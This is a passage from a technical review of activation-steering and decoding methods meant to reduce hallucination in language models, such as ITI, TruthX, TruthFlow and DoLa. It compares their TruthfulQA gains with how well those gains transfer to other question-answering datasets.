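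Such large shifts do surprisingly little harm to the model's predictions. When Li and colleagues shifted heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy rose only from 2.16 to 2.19. They suspect that shifting one head has little effect on fluency or knowledge, but that shifting many heads together can change a general tendency, such as how readily the model repeats a myth.

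### Why the shift costs almost nothing to run

The added term contains no information about the current text. The matrix *Q*, which maps a head's output back to full size, is linear, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and then adding. The program can therefore calculate the effect of the shift once, before anyone asks a question, and combine all the heads of a layer into a single vector:

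$$b_l = \sum_{h \in S_l} Q_l^h\,(\alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h)$$

$S_l$ is the set of selected heads in layer *l*. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output. Storing the vector in the bias makes ITI a small edit to the model file, and the edited model runs at essentially the same speed as the original, however many heads the method selects. DoLa, by contrast, computes extra predictions for every token. Li and colleagues released a LLaMA-2-7B chat model with the ITI edit built in.

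The stored version is a slightly different intervention, because a bias also acts on the tokens of the question. Huang (2026) stresses in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, that editing the last token of a prompt, every token of the prompt, or each newly generated token can have different effects, since later tokens may attend to the edited activations.

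### The original results

Li and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups had trained from LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. They used half of the TruthfulQA questions to choose the heads and find the directions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

| Model | True\*Info, before and after | True answers, before and after | Cross-entropy, before and after |
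|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 42.3% | 31.6% → 45.1% | 2.16 → 2.41 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

These gains were large in 2023, though the models are now long out of date. The multiple-choice scores changed much less. Alpaca's True\*Info score doubled, but its accuracy at ranking the listed answers rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. So ITI changed what the model wrote far more often than it changed which reference answer the model assigned the highest probability.

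GPT-judge rated the written answers. In a blind check on LLaMA-7B, human raters found that it scored truth slightly too high and informativeness slightly too low, but they saw no sign that it favoured the steered model.

The same labels can also help when used in the prompt, without any change to the activations. Li and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B labelled examples from 5% of the questions in its prompt, and it scored 49.5% on True\*Info. ITI scored 43.5% with the same share of the questions, and the two methods together scored 51.4%.

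### More truth, less information

As α increases, LLaMA-7B gives more true answers and also says "I have no comment" more often, so True\*Info rises and then falls. Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to the user, who can raise it if false answers are especially harmful and keep it lower if the answers also have to be useful.

The table above suggests that Vicuna lost more informativeness than Alpaca. If True\*Info is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, dividing it by the share of true answers gives a rough figure for informativeness. By this estimate, Alpaca fell only from about 99% to 98%, so evasive answers contributed little to its gain. Vicuna fell from about 93% to 84%.

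Individual answers show several ways of becoming truthful. Asked which cities get more snow than Montreal, unmodified LLaMA-7B replied that Montreal gets more than any other city in Canada; with ITI it named Buffalo, Syracuse and Burlington. Asked which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, it first said chocolate and then had no comment. A question about cities with more rainfall than Seattle is more awkward. The original answer named New York and Miami, with rainfall figures. The steered answer gave only Seattle's annual rainfall, and it counts among those that ITI "flipped to true". (Some errors merely changed place. The spot where it never stops raining moved from the rain forest to the desert.)

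A model that is already cautious has less to gain from ITI. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran ITI on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, with a prompt and judge under which the unmodified model was already 93.7% truthful. ITI raised truthfulness to 95.7%, but informativeness dropped from 63.0% to 54.9% and True\*Info from 56.7% to 50.9%. The paper attributes the drop to more refusals, though its breakdown shows that refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. Counting only answers like "I have no comment" would therefore miss this kind of loss.

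This trade-off does not hold for every steering method. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats choosing the shift as a control problem and reports a True\*Info score about 17% higher on Llama-3-8B, with informativeness still above 96%.

### TruthX: separating truth from meaning

A true and a false answer usually differ in wording as well as truth, so the difference between their activations reflects both. In *TruthX*, Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) try to separate the two effects before steering.

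The method starts from questions with one true and one false answer each, and compares activations only at tokens that occur in both answers. For the invented pair "Nothing happens if you smash a mirror" and "Bad luck follows if you smash a mirror", it compares activations only at "if you smash a mirror". Since each of these words is the same in both answers, any difference in its activation has to come from the text before it. Shared words at the very start of two answers are useless, because the model has not yet read anything that differs. MC1 on TruthfulQA was 54.2% when only shared tokens were used and 41.6% when all tokens were included.

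The activations then go into an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter code and learns to rebuild the input from that code. TruthX has two encoders, which turn an activation *x* of 4,096 numbers into two codes of 1,024 numbers each, one for truthfulness and one for meaning. A decoder combines them:

$$h_{\text{truth}} = \mathrm{TruthEnc}(x), \qquad h_{\text{sem}} = \mathrm{SemEnc}(x)$$

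$$x' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(h_{\text{sem}} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\text{sem}}, h_{\text{truth}})\big)$$

Attn is an attention operation that lets the semantic code draw on the truthful one. Rebuilding *x* would not by itself make the codes specialise, so the training adds two more objectives. The first is contrastive learning, which pulls some codes together and pushes others apart. For a code *s*, with $S^+$ as the codes that should be close to it and $S^-$ as those that should be distant, the loss is

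$$-\log \frac{\sum_{s' \in S^+} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s, s')/0.1)}{\sum_{s' \in S^+ \cup S^-} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s, s')/0.1)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two codes. In the truthful space, all tokens from true answers belong together and all tokens from false answers belong together. In the semantic space, "mirror" in the true answer belongs with "mirror" in the false one, and other words should be far away. The other objective trains the decoder for editing. It swaps the truthful codes of a matched pair, and the decoder has to turn the true answer's activation into the false one's and vice versa.

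The direction itself is again a difference of means, δ, but in the truthful space. To steer, TruthX encodes the current activation, moves its truthful code by δ both ways, decodes both versions and adds their difference to the original:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Dec}\big(h_{\text{sem}} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\text{sem}}, h_{\text{truth}} + \delta)\big) - \mathrm{Dec}\big(h_{\text{sem}} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\text{sem}}, h_{\text{truth}} - \delta)\big)$$

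$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \Delta$$

δ is fixed, but Δ depends on *x* because the decoder starts from that activation's own codes. A constant bias therefore can't replace the edit, and the auto-encoder has to run for each token. ITI shifts only attention heads, whereas TruthX also edits the outputs of feed-forward networks. In a 32-layer model, TruthX ranks all 64 attention and feed-forward modules by how well it distinguishes true from false in each, then edits the top ten. Zhang and colleagues use α = 1 for written answers and 4.5 for multiple choice. These values are not comparable with ITI's 15, which is a number of standard deviations.

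On Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthX raised True\*Info from 31.9% to 65.5% and MC1 from 34.6% to 54.2%. Reversing δ cut MC1 to 15.5%, while random directions in the truthful space had almost no effect. This is good evidence that δ controls the choice between true and false reference answers. Informativeness rose slightly, from 86.3% to 89.7%. Zhang and colleagues counted uninformative replies such as "I have no comment" among the 817 answers and found 87 with TruthX and 187 with ITI. But when they shrank the codes to 64 numbers, the trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness returned. Truthfulness rose to 78.6%, informativeness fell to 80.9%, and 147 answers were replies of this kind.

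The size of TruthX's advantage is less certain. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested TruthX on the same model in *TruthFlow*, with GPT-4 as the judge and half of TruthfulQA as the test set. True\*Info rose from 44.6% to 49.5%, a gain of about 5 points instead of 34. Even the unmodified model's scores differ by 13 points between the two papers, so only comparisons within a paper are very informative.

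### One direction or several

ITI reads activations at the end of a finished answer but steers a model that is still writing one. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this mismatch by cutting each training answer off at a random point and reading the activation there. Only 19 of the 48 best heads matched those selected using the last token. The method also trains several mutually orthogonal probes per head and adds up their directions with decreasing weights. Most of the improvement came from the random cut-offs. On LLaMA-7B, the extra directions alone raised True\*Info from 29.6% to 36.7%, the cut-offs alone to 49.7%, and both together to 50.2%. Because the sum of several fixed directions is itself fixed, Truth Forest adds the same vector for every question.

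Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, vary the strength as well. They compute a direction for each training question, sort these into clusters and train a separate probe for each cluster. While the model writes, cluster *c* adds the following to the activation *a* of each head selected for it:

$$\alpha\,\big(1 - p_c(a) + \beta\big)\, v_c$$

The probability $p_c(a)$ is the probe's estimate that the activation is truthful, $v_c$ is the cluster's direction, and β is a constant chosen by tuning. An activation that looks false is shifted more than one that looks true, which should reduce overshooting. LLaMA-7B's True\*Info rose from 23.1% to 42.3%, compared with 29.9% for ITI in the same tests. The share of true answers rose more, from 24.0% to 58.0%, so many of the additional true answers were again uninformative.

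IDEEA derives directions from clusters differently. In each head, it clusters the true and false activations separately, usually into two to six clusters, and pairs each false cluster with a true one so that the resulting directions agree as closely as possible. It then picks one of these directions for each new token. One rule is to pick the direction best aligned with the current activation, on the theory that this preserves more of the activation's original content. Averaged over six chat models, this rule raised True\*Info by 34% relative to the unmodified models, compared with 16% for ITI.

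### A direction computed for each question

TruthFlow generates a new vector for each question instead of using a fixed set of directions. For each training question *q*, Wang, Cao and colleagues record the activation $h_q$ at the question's last token in one middle layer. They then append a correct and an incorrect answer, average the activations over the tokens of each, and subtract to get the correction $d_q$ for that question. When they plotted these corrections for Llama-2-7B-Chat, many pointed in a similar direction, but others did not.

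A new question comes without labelled answers, so the method has to predict $d_q$ from $h_q$. It does this with flow matching, a technique from image generation. Imagine a straight path from the activation to the correction:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\, h_q + t\, d_q, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The velocity along this path is $d_q - h_q$. A network learns to predict the velocity from the position $z_t$ and the time *t*. For a new question, the program starts at its $h_q$ and follows the predicted velocities in small steps until *t* = 1. The final position is the estimated correction.

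This estimate is noisy, so TruthFlow projects it onto the main directions in which the training corrections varied, usually 10 to 20 of them. It then multiplies the result by α and adds it to every token in that layer, including those of the question. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, True\*Info rose from 48.0% to 61.2%. Without the projection it reached only 48.2%, so predicting a separate correction for each question had almost no effect by itself. On Gemma-2-9B, the unprojected correction helped more, raising the score from 58.3% to 64.7%, and the projection raised it further to 73.4%. These comparisons don't include a single average correction with the same projection, which would show how much the question-specific part contributes.

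### A varying direction that still fits into the weights

The methods that adapt to the input usually lose ITI's main practical advantage, because a shift that depends on the current activation no longer fits into a constant bias. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, found an exception. They replace ITI's linear probe with a quadratic one, which can draw a curved boundary between true and false activations. Its score is

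$$f(x) = x^\top W x + w^\top x + b$$

and the direction in which this score rises fastest is $2Wx + w$. The steered activation becomes

$$x + \alpha(2Wx + w) = (I + 2\alpha W)\,x + \alpha w$$

The right-hand side is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. If *x* is the direct output of a linear layer, one can multiply that layer's weights by $I + 2\alpha W$ in advance and adjust its bias, and the model runs exactly as fast as before. Zhu and Khalili prove that among smooth probes, only those of degree two or lower allow this. The method does not work directly on the residual stream, because part of the stream passes from layer to layer without going through any weights.

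Their analysis also explains when ITI's difference of means is the right choice. Suppose the true and false activations both follow bell-shaped distributions, with averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and covariances $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, which describe how widely each group spreads in every direction. The best quadratic probe then gives the direction

$$\Sigma_+^{-1}(\mu_+ - x) - \Sigma_-^{-1}(\mu_- - x)$$

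The first term moves the activation towards the average for true answers, and the second moves it away from the average for false ones. If the two covariances are equal, *x* cancels out and the direction is the same for every activation. If the spread is also the same along every axis, the direction is the difference between the two averages.

Whether a quadratic probe prevents overshooting depends on which group of activations, true or false, is more spread out. In a one-dimensional example, the false activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and the true activations have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The formula then gives a push of 4 − 2*x*, which is 4 at the false mean, 2 at the true mean and 0 at *x* = 2. Activations that already look true move less, and the push reverses beyond 2. If the variances are swapped, the push is 2 + 2*x*, which grows as the activation moves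 in the true direction.

Zhu and Khalili tested the method on Llama-2-7B with activations from a single attention head, the one that had the best probe in LLaMA-7B. True\*Info was 20.4% with the quadratic probe, 18.8% with the difference of means and 13.3% with a linear probe. To check whether varying the direction with the activation mattered, they froze the quadratic probe's direction at its average over the training examples, and the score fell to 13.5%. The improvement over the frozen version therefore comes from adapting the direction to each activation. The quadratic probe beat the difference of means by only 1.6 points and had a higher cross-entropy on ordinary text (2.41 against 2.17).

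## How far does a direction learned on TruthfulQA carry to other datasets?

Nearly all the steering results so far were measured on the same dataset that supplied the labels. A direction that separates true from false answers on TruthfulQA might capture truth in general, or something narrower, such as the difference between repeating a myth and rejecting it. Search queries and trivia questions are a good way to test which it captures, because few of them involve a myth.

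### ITI on three new datasets

Li and colleagues took ITI's directions and settings from TruthfulQA and applied them, without further tuning, to LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.71% to 40.16% on MMLU.

With ITI, the model made about 170 more correct choices on the 3,610 Natural Questions, too many to be due to chance. The model had little room to improve on TriviaQA, so even a small gain there removed about 14% of its errors, compared with 9% on Natural Questions and 7% on MMLU. Li and colleagues suspect that ITI helped as much as it did on MMLU because MMLU's questions and answers resemble those of TruthfulQA.

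The scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA measure only how often the model ranks the correct answer above one false answer written by GPT-4, not whether it would write the correct answer itself. On TruthfulQA, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at ranking listed answers by only 3.1 points but raised its True\*Info score for written answers by 11.8 points.

The unmodified model scores 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A language model assigns higher probability to answers that sound likely after the question, and Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the "most plausible sounding but false" answer. A model that hasn't learned the fact would therefore tend to pick the false answer. If the true answer is an obscure actor, for example, GPT-4 might offer a famous one from the same period.

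A score below 50% is therefore compatible with some knowledge. Suppose that a model knows a fifth of the answers and always ranks those correctly, but prefers GPT-4's answer two times out of three on the remaining questions. It would score 46.7%. If steering then made it prefer GPT-4's answer 61% of the time instead of 67%, its score would rise to about 51%, although it still knew only a fifth of the answers. (These proportions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

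GPT-4's false answers also make the new datasets more like TruthfulQA, because every question comes with a tempting falsehood. A direction that makes a model less inclined to repeat myths could help on these datasets but not when the same questions are asked without the listed answers. The false answers seem to have been much less tempting on TriviaQA, probably because its questions are full of clues that leave few plausible alternatives.

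### TruthX gains much less away from home

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using ITI as its developers released it and a version of TruthX trained on TruthfulQA. They added the three parts of FACTOR, in which the model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options.

TruthX raised MC1 on TruthfulQA by 19.6 points, but its gains on other datasets were much smaller. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 54.90% to 59.60%, about a quarter of the TruthfulQA gain. Accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed, going from 66.75% to 66.79%. FACTOR scores rose slightly, from 64.67% to 65.83% on news, from 64.83% to 65.25% on expert passages and from 56.95% to 57.18% on Wikipedia.

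Zhang and colleagues conclude that TruthX does not disrupt the model in new domains and improves it in some. The first claim is well supported, and it matters because ITI did a lot of damage in the same test. ITI gained 2.9 points on Natural Questions and lost 0.8 on TriviaQA, but it lost between 11 and 13 points on each part of FACTOR. It didn't help even on TruthfulQA, where MC1 stayed at 34.64%.

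ITI may perform especially poorly on FACTOR because the task involves no question. The released model stores the shift as a bias, which acts on every token of the passage and the continuation, so a shift learned from short answers to questions also alters how the model processes several sentences of ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They attribute TruthX's smaller side effects to its separate codes for truth and meaning.

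TruthX carries over more easily between related models than between datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one model and applied it to others with activations of the same size. It worked well when the models came from the same base model, as Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-v1.5 do. They infer that pre-training largely determines the direction and fine-tuning changes it little.

### Three papers disagree about the same model

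Two other groups have tested ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat with directions from TruthfulQA, and they got opposite results. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, found that ITI lowered accuracy on all three datasets that Li and colleagues had used, from 62.9% to 60.6% on Natural Questions, from 76.5% to 72.7% on TriviaQA and from 40.3% to 37.3% on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, however, their version of ITI raised MC1 from 33.7% to 40.0%.

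LoFiT also adds vectors to selected attention heads, but it learns them by fine-tuning instead of averaging activations. Training it on TruthfulQA raised MC1 on that dataset by 20.8 points. Scores rose by 1.5 points on Natural Questions and changed by 0.2 points on both TriviaQA and MMLU. TruthX showed nearly the same pattern, with a large gain on TruthfulQA, a small one on Natural Questions and almost none on TriviaQA.

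*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable transfer results for ITI. ITI gained 7.0 points on Natural Questions and 5.3 on TriviaQA, about as much as on TruthfulQA. The paper's own method gained 9.7 and 6.3.

The new method intervenes only when an answer seems to be going wrong. After each token, it averages the verdicts of probes on the 24 best heads to get *p*, the estimated probability that the answer is untruthful. The strength of the intervention is then

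$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha\,p & \text{if } p > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant β is a threshold, usually between 0.4 and 0.5. When *p* exceeds it, the program deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again with steering switched on. This backtracking raised True\*Info on TruthfulQA from 62.1%, which was below the unmodified model's 66.5%, to 80.6%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering comes too late if it starts after the model has gone wrong. Probing only the question gave a lower score, 72.6%, because the probes rated most questions similarly, between 0.3 and 0.5.

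Cheng and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that their probes and vectors capture general features of truth. This is less certain because the score they used, MC2, can rise when the model only becomes more confident in the answers it already prefers. If the model put all its probability on those answers, MC2 would equal its ordinary accuracy.

The TruthX tests indicate how much this could matter. In them, unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat had an accuracy of 54.9% on Natural Questions and 66.8% on TriviaQA, while its MC2 in the tests by Cheng and colleagues was 49.5% and 61.2%. If the questions and prompts were similar, the model could gain over 5 points of MC2 on each dataset by becoming more confident in its choices, without ranking any pair of answers differently. That would account for all of ITI's gain on TriviaQA and most of its gain on Natural Questions. The new method's 9.7-point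 gain on Natural Questions is harder to explain this way.

The baselines are another reason for caution, because the three papers report TriviaQA scores from 61.2% to 76.5% for the same unmodified model. That spread is more than twice as large as any gain they report on the dataset. Differences in prompts explain some of it (Yin and colleagues, for instance, gave the model no examples), and the use of MC2 explains some more.

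### When the model has to write the answer

Wang and colleagues trained their method, TruthFlow, on all of TruthfulQA, applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested transfer to Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They scored the model's written answers for truth and informativeness, as they had on TruthfulQA. They also tested on the 10,000 questions in HaluEval's question-answering part, some of which come from HotpotQA.

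TruthFlow barely improved the model's answers on datasets other than TruthfulQA. The share of true answers rose from 36.74% to 36.82% on HaluEval, from 57.78% to 58.01% on Natural Questions and from 64.02% to 64.90% on TriviaQA. The largest of these gains is about 30 answers in 3,610. True\*Info rose by 0.01, 0.85 and 1.06 points, compared with 13.2 points on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the figures fit better with their more modest statement that TruthFlow maintains the model's performance on unseen data.

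ITI made the answers worse on all three datasets. True\*Info fell from 33.9% to 16.1% on HaluEval, from 50.4% to 38.1% on Natural Questions and from 55.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA. Dividing True\*Info by the share of true answers suggests that informativeness on HaluEval dropped from 92% to 63%. The share of true answers also fell by 11 points, whereas more refusals alone should have raised it, because refusals count as true. The steered model apparently gave more evasive answers and more false ones.

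Llama-3-8B-Instruct may be a difficult case for ITI because its attention heads share keys and values, which *REAL* gives as the likely reason for ITI's failures on newer models. But ITI did not fail completely with this model, since it raised True\*Info on TruthfulQA by 1.4 points.

### Reusing heads on reasoning tasks

*REAL* mainly chooses which heads to steer. For each head, it trains a small network that compresses the activation into a sequence of eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. Two more networks learn which sequences are typical of true answers and which are typical of false ones. It then ranks heads by how well the difference between these two networks' predictions separates true from false held-out answers, and shifts higher-ranked heads more strongly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads it picks hardly overlap with ITI's.

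The transfer test used heads chosen on TruthfulQA, with no further tuning, to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat on two reasoning datasets. MQuAKE questions chain several facts together, and CLUTRR questions require inferring relationships from a short text. This steering raised exact match from 20.95% to 36.40% on MQuAKE and from 38.00% to 51.33% on CLUTRR, compared with 30.40% and 47.00% for ITI with its usual heads. LoFiT scored higher, at 40.52% and 59.78%, and LoFiT with heads chosen by *REAL* reached 42.20% and 63.00%.

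These are by far the largest transfer gains in any of the papers. They are puzzling because nearly all of them are larger than the same method's gain on Natural Questions or TriviaQA elsewhere, although the new tasks have less in common with TruthfulQA. CLUTRR supplies the facts in the text, so a correct answer depends more on reasoning than on recall. Exact match also favors short answers in the expected form, which chat models often don't give. Steering that made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer more directly would raise the score even if its reasoning stayed the same. Comparing the answers before and after steering would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the scores.

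### The results side by side

Each cell in the table gives the unmodified model's score, with the change in points in brackets. All the methods learned from TruthfulQA. The *LoFiT* scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are far too high to be exact-match scores for this model, so they presumably come from ranking answers as well.

| Tested by | Model and score | Method | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Other datasets |
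|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, ranking accuracy | ITI | 25.7 (+3.1) | 46.6 (+4.7) | 89.6 (+1.5) | MMLU 35.7 (+4.5) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ranking accuracy | ITI | 34.6 (0.0) | 54.9 (+2.9) | 66.8 (−0.8) | FACTOR news 64.7 (−11.4), expert 64.8 (−13.1), wiki 57.0 (−13.1) |
| | | TruthX | 34.6 (+19.6) | 54.9 (+4.7) | 66.8 (0.0) | FACTOR news 64.7 (+1.2), expert 64.8 (+0.4), wiki 57.0 (+0.2) |
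| *LoFiT* | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ranking accuracy | ITI | 33.7 (+6.3) | 62.9 (−2.3) | 76.5 (−3.8) | MMLU 40.3 (−3.0) |
| | | LoFiT | 33.7 (+20.8) | 62.9 (+1.5) | 76.5 (+0.2) | MMLU 40.3 (+0.2) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, MC2 | ITI | 51.1 (+6.1) | 49.5 (+7.0) | 61.2 (+5.3) | |
| | | Steering with backtracking | 51.1 (+15.5) | 49.5 (+9.7) | 61.2 (+6.3) | |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, True\*Info | ITI | 48.0 (+1.4) | 50.4 (−12.3) | 55.4 (−8.6) | HaluEval 33.9 (−17.7) |
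| | | TruthFlow | 48.0 (+13.2) | 50.4 (+0.9) | 55.4 (+1.1) | HaluEval 33.9 (0.0) |
| *REAL* | Llama-2-7B-Chat, MC1 on TruthfulQA and exact match elsewhere | ITI | 28.5 (+4.3) | | | MQuAKE 21.0 (+9.5), CLUTRR 38.0 (+9.0) |
| | | ITI with REAL's heads | 28.5 (+8.5) | | | MQuAKE 21.0 (+15.5), CLUTRR 38.0 (+13.3) |
| | | LoFiT | 28.5 (+31.0) | | | MQuAKE 21.0 (+19.6), CLUTRR 38.0 (+21.8) |
| | | LoFiT with REAL's heads | 28.5 (+32.4) | | | MQuAKE 21.0 (+21.3), CLUTRR 38.0 (+25.0) |

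Every method newer than ITI gained more on TruthfulQA than on Natural Questions or TriviaQA, usually several times more. ITI is less consistent, with changes on Natural Questions ranging from +7.0 to −12.3 points. Its worst results on both datasets come from the only test in the table that used written answers to their questions.

### One strength does not suit every question

The intervention strength may be part of the problem. *REAL* reports that on TruthfulQA itself, ITI with Llama-2-7B-Chat reached an MC1 of 35.2% at a strength of 10 but only 26.1% at a strength of 20, below the unmodified model's 28.5%. A strength chosen for TruthfulQA could easily be wrong for another dataset.

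Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the best strength varies even between questions in one dataset, in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat questions from Natural Questions while raising ITI's strength from 5 to 25, and the model answered different questions correctly at different strengths. It did not answer "What flag is red and has a gold star?" correctly at any strength they tried.

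Their method, LITO, therefore tries all five strengths (5, 10, 15, 20 and 25) and chooses afterwards. For each answer, it records the average of the last layer's activations and a confidence score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$c_i = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\Big)^{1/N}$$

A small recurrent network takes the five averages in order of steering strength, so it can use how the answer changes as steering increases. It estimates the probability that each answer is correct. Among the answers with a probability above 0.5, LITO returns the one with the highest confidence. If no answer is above 0.5, it returns "I have no comment". The whole process takes about five times as long as answering once.

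LITO's main results do not measure transfer from TruthfulQA, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues learned the directions separately for each dataset. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they used 1,000 labelled questions from each to find the directions and another 3,000 to train the recurrent network. They also tried directions from representation engineering (RepE), an unsupervised method that gives the model pairs of truthful and untruthful prompts and looks for the main axis along which the activations differ. LITO with RepE still needs labels, because the recurrent network learns from answers marked correct or incorrect.

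The score, called TA, is the geometric mean of truthfulness and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{TA} = \sqrt{\text{truthfulness} \times \text{accuracy}}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and truthfulness also counts refusals. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where "best strength" means the one of the five that turned out best on the test:

| Dataset | Unmodified | ITI, best strength | LITO with ITI | RepE, best strength | LITO with RepE |
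|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 38.8 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 65.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 (42.6 in the RepE tests) | 49.9 | 49.6 | 43.4 | 39.1 |

LITO's advantage on Natural Questions probably comes mostly from declining questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and never declines has a TA of 20. If it declined 40 of the 80 questions it gets wrong, its truthfulness would rise to 60% and its TA to 34.6, with no more correct answers. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say that LITO gives up some accuracy for truthfulness. A much simpler rule, which takes the most confident of the five answers and declines if its confidence is below 0.6, reached 33.5 on Natural Questions and 72.3 on TriviaQA. With Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, this rule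 narrowly beat LITO (72.5 against 72.0).

In the columns for a single strength, ITI had labels from the dataset it was tested on and a strength chosen with hindsight, but it gained only 2.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on TriviaQA. So a weak result on these datasets doesn't necessarily mean that a direction failed to transfer, because this model may lack many of the facts. The much weaker GPT-2 XL did improve on TriviaQA, from 31.3 to 41.5, although TA doesn't show how much of that gain came from refusals.

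Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also trained LITO on each dataset and tested it on the others, using all five of their models. Training on TruthfulQA carried over poorly. Training on TriviaQA carried over much better, and often came close to training on the target dataset itself. They suggest this is because TriviaQA covers a wide range of topics. The amount of data and the form of the answers may also matter. TruthfulQA supplied only 408 training questions, compared with about 4,000 from TriviaQA, and its answers are full sentences, while those of the other three datasets are short phrases. Nearly every other transfer test has relied on TruthfulQA, which was the weakest source of labels in this comparison.

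## Does label-free decoding have to be retuned for each dataset?

Researchers usually choose the settings for contrastive decoding by checking which values give the most correct answers on labelled questions, although the decoding itself uses no labels and learns no direction from a dataset such as TruthfulQA. DoLa's most important setting is the range of layers from which it may take its weaker prediction.

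### Late layers for TruthfulQA, early layers for the rest

Chuang and colleagues divided the layers of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B into an early and a late half, those of LLaMA-33B into three ranges, and those of LLaMA-65B into four. To choose a range for TruthfulQA, they split the questions in two, found the range with the highest MC3 on one part, tested it on the other, and swapped the parts. They did the same for FACTOR, with the news passages as one part and the Wikipedia passages as the other. For GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, they chose the range using a tenth of the training problems. They reused that range for StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning to answer.

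For all four models, the last range performed best on TruthfulQA and the first range performed best on FACTOR and GSM8K. MPT-7B, which comes from a different developer, showed the same pattern.

Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to answer length. TruthfulQA's answers are short and depend on a few key facts, and predictions of such facts are still changing in the late layers. FACTOR's answers are long sentences in which most words carry no fact, and they think a contrast with early layers works better for those words. The explanation also fits GSM8K and StrategyQA, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

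Without validation data, a user would have to guess the range of layers from the kind of answer expected. If the explanation is right, late layers should suit Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where answers are a few words long.

### What a wrong guess costs

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on the news part of FACTOR with several ranges of candidate layers, so their results show how well DoLa performs there with the late half of the layers, the range taken from TruthfulQA. The plausibility threshold τ is 0.1 throughout.

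| Model | Unmodified | DoLa, early half | DoLa, late half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.5% | 62.5% | 53.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.2% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.6% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.8% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% | 46.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.3% | 67.8% | 50.3% |

With LLaMA-7B, choosing the wrong half turns a gain of 4 points into a loss of nearly 5. With Qwen2-7B, it lowers the score by 19 points. In four of the other models the choice makes little difference, but DoLa itself also has little effect on them.

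The opposite mistake seems to lower accuracy less. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted LLaMA-7B's last layer with the word embedding alone on TruthfulQA, MC1 was 31.6%, compared with 32.2% for the tuned range and 25.6% for ordinary decoding. The advantage of late layers on TruthfulQA may also be specific to the models they tested. Da Silva and colleagues found that, of the seven models in the table, only LLaMA-7B had its highest MC1 with the late half of the layers, though most differences were under one percentage point.

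Letting DoLa choose from every layer would avoid the guess, but it isn't a safe default. On FACTOR, it gave LLaMA-7B 57.8%, slightly below ordinary decoding. The divergence rule presumably picks a late layer for some tokens when late layers are available, as it did for many names in the CoNLL-2003 count. *SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024; not the TruthX group) also gave DoLa all the earlier layers. On FACTOR's Wikipedia passages, this setting raised accuracy in only 3 of 14 models, and Gemma-7B fell from 60.4% to 36.1%.

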